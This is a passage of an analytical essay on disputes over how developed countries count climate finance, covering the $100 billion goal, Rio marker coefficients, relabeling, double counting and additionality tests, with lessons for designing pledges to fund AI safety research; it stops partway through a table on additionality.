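# What Climate Finance Accounting Disputes Teach About Pledges to Fund AI Safety Research

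## The $100 billion promise and the idea of a pledge for AI safety

Climate finance is money for cutting greenhouse gas emissions or adapting to a changing climate. In UN negotiations, the term usually means money that flows from developed to developing countries. In 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion of it a year by 2020, and they later extended the promise to 2025. Whether they kept it is disputed. *COP29* (Gabbatiss, Deleja-Hotko and colleagues, 2024), an investigation for the news site Carbon Brief, reports an official total of $115.9 billion for 2022 and an estimate by the charity Oxfam that the donors' real effort that year was $28–35 billion.

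The dispute over climate finance accounting is relevant to a newer proposal that AI companies and governments commit a set amount, or a set share of their budgets, to AI safety research, meaning research to reduce the harm AI systems may cause. Such a pledge would closely resemble the climate pledge, because contributors would promise a large sum for a loosely defined activity and count their own contributions. If general AI investment (spending on building, improving, running or selling AI that is not aimed at reducing harm) counts as safety research, a company can meet the pledge without changing anything it does.

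### How the number arose

The $100 billion figure was proposed without a definition of what would count towards it, and none followed. In June 2009 the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, proposed "a working figure" of around $100 billion a year by 2020 to get the talks past what he called a stand-off over hypothetical figures (Wynn, *UK's Brown proposes $100 billion annual climate fund*, Reuters). The economist Nicholas Stern welcomed the speech but pointed out, in CCCEP's *Lord Stern welcomes Gordon Brown's speech on climate change*, that Brown wanted the money to be additional to existing aid yet would let up to 10 per cent of it come from aid. Stern also thought, based on UN estimates, that developing countries would need $100 billion a year for adaptation alone. The eventual promise was $100 billion a year for adaptation and emission cuts combined.

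Stern then worked with Ethiopia's prime minister, Meles Zenawi, on a proposal for $50 billion a year by 2015 and $100 billion by 2020, which Meles took to the Copenhagen climate conference that December, according to the London School of Economics. By then the European Union was talking about €100 billion a year. On 17 December, US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the United States would join a goal of $100 billion, provided that all major economies cut emissions and were transparent about it (*Remarks at the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 2009). She mainly had in mind China's transparency about its emissions. When a reporter asked where the money would come from, she said that the task for the next two days was to agree on the money and that discussion of how to fund it could wait.

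Paragraph 8 of the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), from the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC), commits developed countries to "mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 from "a wide variety of sources, public and private, bilateral and multilateral". US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton had used almost the same words the day before. The paragraph lists broad purposes, such as adaptation and forest protection, but gives no test for deciding whether a project serves them. It also sets no base year and no rule for valuing a loan or crediting a government with private money. The phrase "new and additional" appears in the paragraph's general opening and beside a smaller promise of $30 billion for 2010–2012, but not in the sentence on the $100 billion, so a donor and a recipient could each read the text in their own favour. Elsewhere, the Accord promises "rigorous, robust and transparent" accounting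 but leaves the method to existing and future guidelines.

The Accord's standing was also weak. A group of leaders negotiated it outside the regular drafting groups, and after a closing session of nearly 13 hours the full conference agreed only to "take note" of it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Negotiators may have had to keep the pledge vague to agree on any number at all. *A fair share of climate finance*, from the think tank ODI, accepts that this may explain why there was no formula for dividing the $100 billion among donors, but adds that without one it is hard to hold any single country to account. *Rebooting a failed promise of climate finance* (2021), a commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, goes further, arguing that nobody can know whether the donors delivered because the pledge left open what types of funding could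 count.

### Who reports, and what the OECD adds up

The most widely cited totals come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. The OECD has tracked the goal since 2015, at the donors' request.

Donor governments first register their aid projects in an OECD database and tag each one with a Rio marker of 2 if climate is the principal objective, 1 if it is a significant but secondary one, and 0 if it is neither. Gabbatiss and colleagues explain that most donors then use these markers to calculate the climate finance total they report to the UNFCCC, each by its own method. EU members also report to the European Commission.

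The methods chapter of the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* sets out the four streams that the OECD adds to reach its total. Bilateral public money comprises grants, loans and equity investments from a donor's own aid agencies and development banks, and the figures come from donors' reports to the UNFCCC or advance copies of them. Multilateral money comes from institutions such as the World Bank. Since developing countries own part of these institutions, the OECD credits only a share of each one's lending to developed countries. That share is 71.3 per cent for the World Bank's main lending arm and 28.6 per cent for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Development banks provided $71.3 billion in climate finance in 2024, of which the OECD counted $50.5 billion towards the total in this way.

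The smallest stream is export credits, which are loans, guarantees and insurance from official export agencies, mostly for renewable energy. The last stream is private finance that public money has "mobilised", for example when a development bank guarantees a commercial loan to a solar plant. When several public funders back one project, each is supposed to claim only its own share of the private money. The OECD leaves out what developing countries spend at home or give to one another, as well as private investment that involved no public funder.

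By this method, developed countries reached $83.3 billion in 2020, the original deadline, and $89.6 billion in 2021, as The Hindu reported. They passed the goal in 2022 with $115.9 billion, then reached $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). In its earlier scenarios, the OECD had not projected a total as high as the 2022 figure before 2025. The 2024 total includes $57.7 billion in multilateral money and $30.5 billion in private finance, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth. The remaining amount, about $48.5 billion, is bilateral money and export credits.

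These figures are published late, and some are uncertain. The OECD had to estimate one unnamed donor's bilateral finance in 2023 and 2024 from general aid data. Figures for 2025, the last year of the goal, will not exist before 2027. They could show a drop, since the United States has stopped contributing to climate funds (Abnett, 2026, *Wealthy countries' climate finance hit record high in 2024, OECD says*, Reuters).

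### India's objection

The first big dispute over the totals broke out with the first total. In October 2015, shortly before the Paris climate conference, the OECD and a research group, the Climate Policy Initiative, estimated that developed countries had mobilised $52 billion in 2013 and $62 billion in 2014. The OECD's head said they were more than halfway there. In a discussion paper of 27 November, India's Ministry of Finance, in *Climate Change Finance, Analysis of a Recent OECD Report*, replied that the true flow was a small fraction of that. (The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily give the government's view, though a senior official signed the foreword.)

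The ministry had four objections. The OECD counted commitments, although only money that has crossed a border is a flow. It did not try to separate new money from aid that donors had moved from other purposes. It relied on agencies to label their own projects as climate finance, and they had every reason to apply the label too broadly. And it counted loans in full, although a country that borrows on near-commercial terms to repair typhoon damage eventually pays for the repairs itself.

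The ministry tested the third objection by searching the titles and summaries of World Bank projects for words such as "drought", "floods" and "solar". It found $3.4 billion of plausible climate lending in 2014, or $0.6 billion on a stricter reading, while the bank had reported $9.4 billion. A keyword search will miss projects whose summaries use other words, so this evidence is suggestive at best, but a gap of that size calls for an explanation.

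The ministry's own totals are less reliable than its objections. Its best-known figure is the $2.2 billion that 17 special climate funds had paid out by June 2015. Donors had pledged $32 billion to these funds and deposited $17 billion, and the funds had committed about $14 billion to projects. These figures show clearly how the amount shrinks at each stage between pledge and payment. But the $2.2 billion is not comparable with the OECD's estimate, because it covers all the years since the funds began and excludes the ordinary aid budget. Carbon Brief's investigation repeats the claim that India's estimate was 26 times smaller than the OECD's, a ratio that comes from dividing the OECD's yearly average of $57 billion by this running total.

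The paper's second calculation starts from the OECD's $62 billion for 2014. The ministry halves this to $31 billion, assuming that agencies over-report twofold. Converting loans to their grant equivalent, the part that is in effect given away, reduces the figure to $5.2 billion, and removing aid diverted from other purposes reduces it to $3 billion. Finally, the ministry spreads this over a project cycle of five to seven years and gets less than $1 billion a year. The last step looks like a mistake. If donors commit $3 billion every year and each project pays out over six years, each year's payments come from six years of commitments and still total about $3 billion. Dividing by the length of the project cycle makes sense only for donors who have just started.

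None of this vindicates the OECD's figure, because the four objections hold even if the ministry's sums are wrong. The OECD and India made different choices on points the Copenhagen text did not address, and neither could show from the text that the other was wrong.

### The $300 billion goal

Governments replaced the $100 billion goal at COP29, the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024, without agreeing on a common definition of climate finance. The new goal is at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". Governments also called on all actors to raise at least $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. *Restoring trust in the climate finance regime* (2026), by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, warns that without clearer standards donors may meet the new targets through "creative accounting and expensive financing instruments".

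Under the Paris Agreement's new reporting rules, countries have had to file biennial transparency reports since 2024, which cover climate finance among other things. By mid-November 2026 they had submitted 140 first reports, and the next are due on 31 December 2026, according to a draft of the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Donors may now state their loans in grant equivalents but do not have to, so an official total on that basis is unlikely. The rules also delay the data, because reports are now due at the end of every second year instead of the start. The OECD puts the resulting lag at three to four years.

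A UNFCCC finance committee is due to make the first official check of progress towards the $300 billion in 2028. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) still called for work over the next two years on a framework for tracking that progress.

Governments are having that argument in a two-year work programme on climate finance, which they set up at COP30 in Belém in 2025. The programme covers, among other things, the article of the Paris Agreement under which developed countries "shall provide" finance. At COP31 in Antalya, which ended on 22 November 2026, the proposed overall agreement collapsed. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a text that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, Chatterjee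 and Kung (2026) put most of the blame on the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

The work programme survived as a separate decision. Palmuu (2026), writing for the same group in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, reports that it will run through 2027 and 2028, with written submissions, workshops and an annual report by two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Its discussions are to be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive", as developed countries insisted. Developing countries still want it to deal with what developed countries owe, while developed countries want it to consider new contributors too. The provisions Palmuu quotes would not oblige anyone to adopt a definition.

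### A pledge for AI safety

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes three main uses that a frontier AI company has for its compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The company can serve customers by using its models to answer their questions and write their code. It can do capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. Or it can do safety research, which makes those models less likely to cause harm. Safety research includes working out what goes on inside a model, testing whether it could help someone build a weapon, and finding ways to supervise systems that are good at producing false but convincing output. All three uses compete for the same chips, and Gan observes that an outsider can tell training a model from running one more easily than they can tell safety research from capability research.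 Legitimate safety work can also make a model more capable.

The best-known proposal for a spending target is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023). They released a first version in October 2023, a week before the AI Safety Summit in Britain, as Insurance Journal reported, and *Science* published the final one in May 2024. They call on major tech companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into "ensuring AI safety and ethical use". As evidence of neglect they cite an estimate that only 1–3 per cent of AI publications concern safety, though a count of papers is little guide to spending. Their list of research areas is helpful but wide, running from the inner workings of models to reducing bias and defending against cyberattacks. They also describe a third of the budget as "comparable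 to their funding for AI capabilities". Read literally, that leaves up to another third for unspecified work that is neither safety nor capabilities. The proposal is clear as a call to action, but as a basis for accounts it is about as incomplete as paragraph 8 of the Copenhagen Accord, as is any company or government pledge that only names a sum for safety.

Five questions went unanswered in Copenhagen, and any pledge to spend money on AI safety research has to answer them too.

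1. What counts? The pledge needs a test that a stranger could apply to a particular project. "Ethical use" is not yet such a test, and neither was "the needs of developing countries".
2. Whose money? A joint promise without shares binds nobody in particular. If a government pays for safety work inside a company, the pledge must also settle which of them may claim it.
3. Above what baseline? A company that already employs a safety team could otherwise pledge that team's existing budget. A target in the form of a share, like the one-third proposal, needs a fixed denominator as well, or the company can meet it by redrawing what belongs to its research budget.
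4. Valued how? In climate finance the hard case is the loan. In AI it is likely to be compute, since a company that gives researchers time on its own chips could report the price it charges customers or the much lower cost of running chips that would have stood idle.
5. Checked by whom? The climate donors tag their own projects, and the OECD, at the donors' request, adds up the results.

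## Vague definitions and relabeling in climate finance

Relabeling means counting existing or unrelated spending towards a pledge by changing its description. Suppose a donor already plans to pay for a rural road. If an official adds a paragraph about floods to the project file and tags the road as climate finance, the donor's climate total goes up, although the road and its cost stay the same. Gibson, in *How climate finance to help poor countries became a global shell game*, attributes many inflated totals largely to this kind of relabeling.

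Relabeling is usually not fraud, because fraud requires a false statement or a broken rule. In 2023 Reuters investigated a hotel, a chain of ice-cream shops and other odd projects that governments had reported as climate finance. Reuters concluded that the governments had broken no rules, because the pledge came with no official guidelines on what counts as climate finance. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo carried the story as *Nations who pledged to fight climate change are sending money*.

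Honest errors can raise or lower the climate finance total, while relabeling can only raise it. In 2009, for example, a donor paid for "reforestation for renewable energy in Rwanda" but gave it no climate tag, which lowered the total, according to *Climate finance* (2024), a report from Development Initiatives, a research group that tracks aid.

Relabeling is hardest to distinguish from real redesign, in which the donor changes the project itself to serve a climate purpose. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who tag projects, gives the example of a health system. A donor may tag a project as adaptation if it designs the project to help clinics cope with the extra water-borne disease that climate change causes, but not if it wants the clinics to treat water-borne disease in general. The distinction makes sense,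 but the two projects could pay for the same nurses and drugs, and an outsider who reads only the project files would see a difference of one sentence. Better evidence of redesign would be a budget line or an activity that the original plan lacked.

A donor's motive does not reliably show whether its climate finance figures are inflated. Gaia Larsen of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, told Reuters that borderline claims often involve no deliberate attempt to mislead but can still pad the numbers.

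### Why governments never agreed on a definition

Under the working definition of the UN climate convention's finance committee, climate finance aims to reduce emissions and to make people and ecosystems less vulnerable to climate change. This describes a purpose but doesn't specify which activities qualify, whether loans count the same as grants, or how much of the funding for a project with several aims to count.

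Attempts to go further have failed because governments object to different limits. Joe Thwaites, who follows climate finance for the US environmental group NRDC, told Gabbatiss and colleagues that developed countries oppose restricting the definition to certain financial instruments, while oil states oppose excluding fossil fuel projects. A strict definition would have to do both, so both groups would oppose it, and UN climate decisions need consensus.

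Reuters' interviews support this account, but they also show that rich and poor countries are each divided among themselves. Ghana's climate finance negotiator said that his country would not accept any definition that disallowed gas, while officials from small island states said that fossil fuel projects should never count. Most developed countries agree that gas should qualify rarely or not at all, but Japan has supported it as a transitional fuel. Gabriela Blatter, a Swiss government adviser, denied that rich countries want to be free to claim "anything under the sun" and said that they want to respect each country's right, under the Paris Agreement, to choose its own path. That is a fair point about gas in Ghana, but a weaker defence of an ice-cream shop in Tokyo, which no developing country had made part of its climate plans.

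The obstacle is more political than technical. Development Initiatives points to the Climate Bonds Initiative, which lists the activities that a "climate bond" may fund, and to similar lists in the EU and South-East Asia. Such lists have drawbacks. The Climate Bonds list excludes all fossil fuel investment, including work that would sharply cut emissions from a power station that will not close early. But anyone can check whether a project is on the list.

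Development Initiatives also links the missing definition to how negotiators set the $100 billion figure. They chose a round number, which does not limit what can count towards it. If they had added up the costs of a list of needs, only spending on those needs could have counted. The target that Bengio and colleagues propose for AI safety, a third of research budgets, is not based on a costed list either.

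### How a tag became an accounting unit

With no definition to apply, most donors used a tag they already had, the OECD's Rio markers. In 1997 the OECD's statistics group approved "policy markers" for aid, including one for the environment. The Rio markers, named after the three environmental conventions that came out of the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro, followed in surveys from around 1999. They became a permanent part of the OECD's aid database in 2008. A marker for adaptation joined the one for emission cuts in 2009, the year of the Copenhagen pledge.

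The markers were meant to show how far donors were building environmental aims into ordinary aid. Gurresø and Jackson (2025), in *Enhancing Transparency and Accountability in Climate Finance Mobilization*, note that the OECD warned as early as 2012 that the markers were suited to describing aid, not to tracking progress towards a financial target. The OECD still calls the data "descriptive rather than quantitative" in its handbook.

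In most countries the official who designs a project also proposes its tag. If the project's documents state no climate objective, the score is 0. Otherwise, the tag is "principal" if the donor would not have funded the project without its climate objective, and "significant" if the donor would have funded it anyway but adjusted it to serve a climate aim. A quality team then usually checks some or all of the tags. The OECD also reviews them but has no power to correct them.

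A donor converts the tag into an amount of climate finance by multiplying the project's cost by a fixed percentage, or coefficient, and reports the result to the UNFCCC. The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2024) covers 30 donors, of which 26 start from the Rio markers and 20 mainly use fixed coefficients. Those 20 count principal projects in full, except Switzerland, which counts 85 per cent. They differ much more on significant projects.

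Take a $10 million programme to repair rural water systems, in which $1 million pays for protection against drought. If every donor tags it as significant, the same programme yields these amounts of climate finance:

| Share counted | Donors that use it | Climate finance reported |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Canada, New Zealand (50% for disaster risk work) | $3 million |
| 40% | EU institutions, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | $4 million |
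| 50% | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland | $5 million |
| 100% | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | $10 million |

Every donor here reports more than the $1 million spent on drought. If the drought work had cost $6 million, Canada and Germany would both have reported too little. A flat percentage can therefore be wrong for each project and still give a correct total, if it matches the average climate share of all projects with that tag. Donors do not seem to have calculated that average. When Development Initiatives asked officials how they had chosen their coefficients, they usually said the figure was a reasonable approximation or was in line with other donors.

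Fixed coefficients also reward small changes to projects. A donor that counts 50 per cent of any project tagged 1 can add a $100,000 drought study to a $10 million programme, move its tag from 0 to 1 and report $5 million in climate finance. An AI company that counted a set share of every "safety-relevant" project would have the same incentive to apply that label to projects with little safety content.

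The alternative is to assess each project separately. Britain looks at a project's components, and in 2022 it counted 48 per cent of an urban poverty programme in Bangladesh as climate finance because two of the five components concerned climate. This method is more accurate but takes far more work. It can also be harder to check, because donors do not have to publish the share they used.

France lent €20 million for an institute near Casablanca that trains people for the pharmaceutical industry, and it appears to have counted €17.7 million of this as climate finance, with €12.3 million for emission cuts and €5.4 million for adaptation. According to UNCTAD's *Beyond creative accounting* (2026), the published description mentions vocational training and technical assistance but not climate. The project has only "significant" tags. France told the OECD that its main development agency uses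 that tag for projects with climate shares of 5 to just under 50 per cent, and that its other agencies count 40 per cent of the funding. Neither method produces €17.7 million. Unpublished project papers may explain the figure, but outsiders cannot check.

### What the tagged projects contain

Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022), in *Consistent and replicable estimation of bilateral climate finance*, ran the broadest test of the tags. They read a sample of 1,500 aid projects, classified each by its relevance to climate, and trained a language model on those classifications. They then ran the model on the descriptions of 2.7 million projects in the OECD's database. The model classified about 32 per cent of the projects that donors had tagged as "principal" as having no link to climate, though in theory projects with that tag would not exist without their climate objective.

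Agreement varied widely between donors. The model's classifications matched about 90 per cent of the principal tags from Canada and Portugal, 38 per cent of France's and 19 per cent of Japan's. France and Japan together provided nearly half of all bilateral climate finance between 2017 and 2020, so their tags affect the total more than most donors' tags do. Egli (2022), in *COP27*, estimates that climate finance for 2016–2019 was around 40 per cent lower than donors reported. He adds that donors left some clearly relevant projects untagged.

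These figures depend on project descriptions, which are often short and sometimes missing. A donor's one-line database entry for a dam may omit a sound climate rationale that appears in the 80-page proposal. Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022) measured the effect of such omissions in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*. They trained a similar classifier on adaptation projects that researchers had re-tagged from the database entries alone. They compared its results with those of experts from the charity CARE, who had re-tagged 117 projects using detailed project information. The classifier rated 54 per cent of the tags on those projects as too high, compared with 22 per cent for the experts.

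Borst and colleagues used that gap to correct their main result. For the five largest donors, the raw classifier rated 75 per cent of adaptation tags from 2010 to 2019 as too high, and the correction lowered this to 32 per cent, with a plausible range of 20 to 48 per cent. The match with Toetzke's 32 per cent is a coincidence, since the two teams measured different things. Gurresø and Jackson cite the corrected figure as an overreporting rate for all providers' climate finance, but it covers only adaptation projects from five countries. It also includes projects that should have had a lower tag as well as those that should have had none.

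The same problem affects the ranking of countries. Japan's typical description is 78 characters long, against 315 for the other large donors, so a text classifier will be biased against Japan. But short descriptions probably do not fully explain Japan's ranking. Development Initiatives compared donors' tags with those the OECD suggests for each type of project, a test that does not depend on how descriptions are worded, and Japan and France again deviated most. Japan's tags moved much closer to the OECD's suggestions in 2022.

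Donors also classify the same kind of funding differently. Between 2013 and 2016, Sweden, Denmark and Japan all gave general funding to the International Union for Conservation of Nature. Sweden tagged adaptation as a principal objective of its funding, Denmark tagged it as a significant objective, and Japan tagged it as not an objective. General funding all goes into one budget, so at least two of the three tags must misdescribe what the money funded, whatever each donor intended.

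Official audits suggest that following the rules more carefully would not solve this. Denmark's Auditor General examined reviews of the country's climate aid for 2016–2018. The reviewers had disagreed with the original tag on more than half of the commitments, judging some too high and others too low, yet the Auditor General found that Denmark had followed the OECD's guidance. The European Court of Auditors examined climate spending inside the EU, which uses a version of the same system, and judged the coefficients unreasonable for nine of 24 projects in Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme. The EU case is closer to a pledge on AI safety, because both require officials to decide how much of a research project serves a particular aim.

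### Hotels, ice cream and coal

Donors reported more than 40,000 climate finance contributions, worth over $182 billion, for 2015–2020. Reuters and Big Local News, a journalism programme at Stanford University, examined about a tenth of the records, asked 27 countries for details and checked the answers against other databases. They found that at least $3 billion had gone to projects that did little or nothing about climate change, and that contributions worth more than $65 billion were described too vaguely to show what the money had bought.

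Italy counted as climate finance a $4.7 million investment that helped the chocolate maker Venchi open shops across Asia. A ministry spokesperson said the project had a climate component but would not say what it was. The United States counted a $19.5 million loan to expand a hotel in Haiti, because the plans included stormwater controls and hurricane protection. Belgium counted $8,226 for a film, a love story set in the Argentine rainforest, because it touches on deforestation.

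These cases made the headlines, but they involve little money. Japan had lent at least $2.4 billion for a coal-fired power station at Matarbari in Bangladesh, which is most of the $2.6 billion that went to the five projects at the top of Reuters' story. Japan argued that the plant uses efficient technology and will emit about 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year less than a typical plant of its size. It will still emit 6.8 million tonnes a year, so the saving is about 6 per cent, and it exists only if Bangladesh would otherwise have built a typical coal plant. By that reasoning, almost any new project counts as climate finance if someone can imagine a higher-emitting alternative. An AI company could similarly count the full cost of training a new model as safety research if the model is slightly less prone to harmful behaviour than its predecessor.

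Reuters' reporters followed leads and did not draw a random sample, so it would be a mistake to multiply their $3 billion by ten. Reuters' *Search our database of questionable climate funding* lists 74 contributions as examples, and a few donors account for most of them. Gabbatiss and colleagues later searched the OECD's database and found at least $6.5 billion in climate-tagged funding for projects involving coal, oil and gas between 2012 and 2021. They stress that most climate finance goes to projects with a clear link to climate.

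### Britain's new rule and the World Bank's percentages

A donor can relabel many projects at once by changing how it counts them. In 2023 Britain, which had a reputation as one of the stricter donors, decided to count as climate finance 30 per cent of its humanitarian aid to the tenth of countries most vulnerable to climate change. The rule has some logic, since droughts and floods cause many of the emergencies in these countries. Britain had previously assessed such programmes one by one. UNCTAD identified 105 programmes from the previous ten years that the rule would probably have covered. Under those assessments, only two had a climate share above 30 per cent, and most had none.

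The rule and other changes to Britain's counting method that year added £1.7 billion to the country's projected climate finance without any new funds, according to an independent audit cited by Gabbatiss and colleagues. The increase equals about 15 per cent of Britain's £11.6 billion pledge. The government said the changes brought Britain closer to other donors' practice. When donors set their own rules, a strict donor gets less credit for the same spending and can get more by loosening its rules. In *Rich countries overstating “true value” of climate finance*, Oxfam called on the next government to reverse the changes. Oxfam discounts overly generous claims of climate relevance in its own totals.

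Development banks count a percentage of each project as climate finance instead of using the Rio markers. The World Bank's numbers have drawn similar criticism, even though this method should avoid the worst effects of a flat coefficient. Gurresø and Jackson cite a 2022 Oxfam study that concluded the bank's climate finance could be overstated by as much as 40 per cent. Development Initiatives trained a model to find projects whose text did not fit their climate label, and it flagged one in five at the World Bank and one in 50 at Britain's foreign ministry. The British check flagged 47 of 1,939 labelled activities, as well as 50 unlabelled ones that Development Initiatives thought might deserve the label. Because it compared each activity with the ministry's usual labelling, it could detect inconsistent decisions but would have missed labelling that was consistently too generous.

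UNCTAD cites research showing that a growing share of the World Bank's finance for emission cuts comes from projects in which those cuts make up only a small percentage, and that fewer of the projects now track their effect on emissions. Even when a bank reports that percentage accurately, the cuts may be an afterthought. For example, a bank that adds efficient light bulbs to hundreds of ordinary buildings can report a large climate total without changing what it builds.

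### How much of the rise is real

Between 2009 and 2023, bilateral aid with a "significant" climate tag grew tenfold, according to UNCTAD. Aid with a "principal" tag nearly tripled, but aid with no climate objective grew at roughly the same rate. Almost all of the apparent shift towards climate therefore came from aid with the "significant" tag, which is easier to qualify for. One would expect this pattern if donors were relabeling aid, but also if they were sincerely working climate aims into their existing programmes.

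Development Initiatives tried to separate changes in projects from changes in labelling. It trained a model on the British foreign ministry's 2022 labelling decisions and applied it to earlier years. Of the projects the model classed as climate finance, the ministry had labelled 85 per cent as such in 2022 but only 56 per cent in 2011. British climate finance had grown by 7 per cent since 2016 when the 2022 standard was applied to every year, compared with 34 per cent in the official figures.

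Defenders of the donors reasonably reply that the early figures were too low, and that some later tagging was not greenwashing but the correction of earlier omissions. Donors had not screened $37.4 billion of their aid for climate relevance in 2009, compared with $4 billion in 2021. Tagging a project often meant extra paperwork, and officials had little reason to do it before the pledge. Even among renewable energy projects, donors tagged only 58 per cent of the money as cutting emissions in 2009, compared with 85 per cent in 2023.

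The reply works better for the current level of climate finance than for its growth. If donors were already paying for solar farms in 2009 without tagging them, today's total may be more accurate than the critics allow, but less of it is new. Development Initiatives estimates that bilateral climate finance from aid budgets rose from $4.5 billion in 2009 to $22.4 billion in 2022, a fivefold increase. If the unscreened aid had the same mix of projects as the screened aid, the rise was from $8.9 billion to $24.1 billion, less than threefold. In the official figures, the climate share of bilateral aid goes from 6 to 16 per cent. UNCTAD similarly considers the starting figure almost certainly too low and the final one too high.

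A company that starts labeling its safety research only after making a pledge will produce the same kind of curve. Its safety spending will look low in the early years and high in the later ones because it labeled only the later projects. To show real growth, it would have to apply the new labels to its old projects.

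## Double counting and the test of new money

A correctly labelled climate project can still inflate the reported total. Donors may count the same money twice or pay for the project by cutting other aid, so that developing countries receive no more than before.

Double counting takes three forms. A donor can count the same money towards two targets, two contributors can both claim it, or a donor can announce it twice.

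### One sum, two targets

Rich countries had a target for aid long before they had one for climate finance. In 1970 the United Nations endorsed a goal that each of them give 0.7 per cent of its gross national income as official development assistance (ODA). The OECD's donor committee defines ODA as aid that comes from government bodies, has the development and welfare of poorer countries as its main aim, and is concessional, meaning a gift or a loan on easier terms than the market offers.

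A grant for drought-resistant seed in Malawi meets all these conditions and is also climate finance. The donor can count it towards both the 0.7 per cent target and the $100 billion goal, and no rule forbids this. UNCTAD therefore describes most climate finance as "double-counted by definition". *Is Climate Finance Towards $100 Billion “New and Additional”?* (Mitchell, Ritchie and Tahmasebi, 2021) estimates that developed countries also count almost three-quarters of their climate finance as aid. The OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024) explains that both totals draw largely on the same project records.

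Each total may be accurate on its own, but if both include much of the same money, a developing country that expects two separate sums will receive less than it thought it was promised.

Under the present rules, a donor can be sure of avoiding the overlap only by making its climate finance ineligible as aid. That usually means lending on harder terms, which few recipients would welcome. UNCTAD suggests splitting projects that serve both purposes, so that a $10 million irrigation scheme with a 40 per cent climate share would add $4 million to the climate total and $6 million to the aid total. Separate accounts are possible in practice. According to *Seeing Double* (Hattle, 2023), a study for the charity CARE Denmark, Luxembourg reports part of its climate finance separately from its aid.

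A similar overlap exists between environmental targets. Gurresø and Jackson warn that a project tagged with several principal objectives can be counted two, three or four times. Within climate finance, donors usually prevent this by applying only the higher of the two percentages when a project is tagged for both emission cuts and adaptation. But adding a donor's climate total to its biodiversity total may still count the same forest project twice.

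### One sum, two contributors

Suppose Norway pays $100 million into a development bank, which lends the money to a solar park. If Norway reports its payment and the bank reports its loan, the two reports add up to $200 million. The OECD avoids this by counting the money only when it leaves the bank.

It then credits developed countries with only a share of each bank's lending, because some of the money is attributable to developing-country shareholders. It calculates this attribution share from what countries have paid in, recently and in the past, and from the bank's capacity to borrow on capital markets. The shares range from 4.8 per cent at the Development Bank of Latin America to 100 per cent at the European Investment Bank. If the World Bank's main lending arm lends the solar park $100 million, the total includes $71.3 million and excludes the developing-country shareholders' part.

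These shares are approximations, and the OECD last updated nearly all of them in 2020. They may now credit developed countries with slightly too much. UNCTAD notes that the share of contributions to the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, coming from outside the OECD's donor committee grew from 2 to 11 per cent between the 13th and 20th funding rounds.

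The shares also prevent double counting only within the OECD's own total. The UNFCCC Standing Committee on Finance's *Report on common practices regarding climate finance definitions, reporting and accounting methods* found that 19 of the 24 donors with finance obligations under the climate convention list their general contributions to multilateral institutions in their national reports. A researcher who adds those reports to the banks' own figures will count some money twice. The committee found little information on how the reporting systems guard against this.

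Private investment can also be counted more than once when several public funders support it. Say a French and a German agency together guarantee an $80 million commercial loan to a wind farm. If each claims to have mobilised the whole loan, the reported total rises by $160 million. The OECD's method credits each agency with only a share, which depends on the type of finance, the agency's role in the deal and its place in the order of repayment. It also credits public banks in the recipient country with a share. A government and an AI company that jointly fund a safety laboratory would need a similar rule, or each could report the laboratory's entire budget.

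Dividing the credit doesn't show that the public money made a difference, though. If the commercial bank would have lent to the wind farm without any guarantee, the agencies divided the $80 million correctly but mobilised none of it.

### One sum, two announcements

A government can announce the same money when it promises it, when it commits it to a project and when it pays it out. Hattle records that France and Germany both restated earlier pledges in reports to the UN. France had pledged €6 billion a year, and Germany had pledged to increase its climate finance from €4 billion to €6 billion by 2025. Restating a pledge does no harm unless someone counts it as additional money.

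Official accounts also run this risk, though it is less visible there. According to the UNFCCC Standing Committee on Finance, 12 of the 24 donors report their bilateral climate finance when they pay it out, six when they commit it, and five at either stage, depending on the project. If a donor reports a $50 million grant when it signs the contract and again when it transfers the money, the grant appears in two years' totals. This is the easiest form of double counting to prevent, since a donor only has to choose one stage and stick to it.

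### Four tests of additionality

Additionality is the requirement that pledged money come on top of what the donor would otherwise have spent. Climate negotiators usually call such money "new and additional", a phrase that dates from a 1989 UN General Assembly decision and entered the climate convention in 1992. Some donors have argued that the requirement covered only the smaller promise for 2010–2012, because the Copenhagen Accord does not attach the phrase directly to the $100 billion. Mitchell and colleagues reply that climate agreements have consistently required additionality since 1992, and that most countries and observers read the Accord in that context.

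Governments have never agreed on how to test whether climate finance is new money. Hattle reports that the UNFCCC's finance committee has listed eight possible definitions and that governments adopted none of them. Each donor chooses its own definition, and the 24 donors use four between them.

Germany counts all finance that it newly commits or pays out in a given year as new and additional. Thirteen other donors do much the same. This test is close to a tautology, because whatever a donor spends this year counts as this year's money. A donor that halved its climate budget would still pass. The test only stops donors from carrying last year's money over into this year's total.

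Hattle's figures for Germany in 2020, which include the country's share of climate finance from the EU and multilateral institutions, show how much depends on the choice.

| Test | Donors that use it | German climate finance that passes, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
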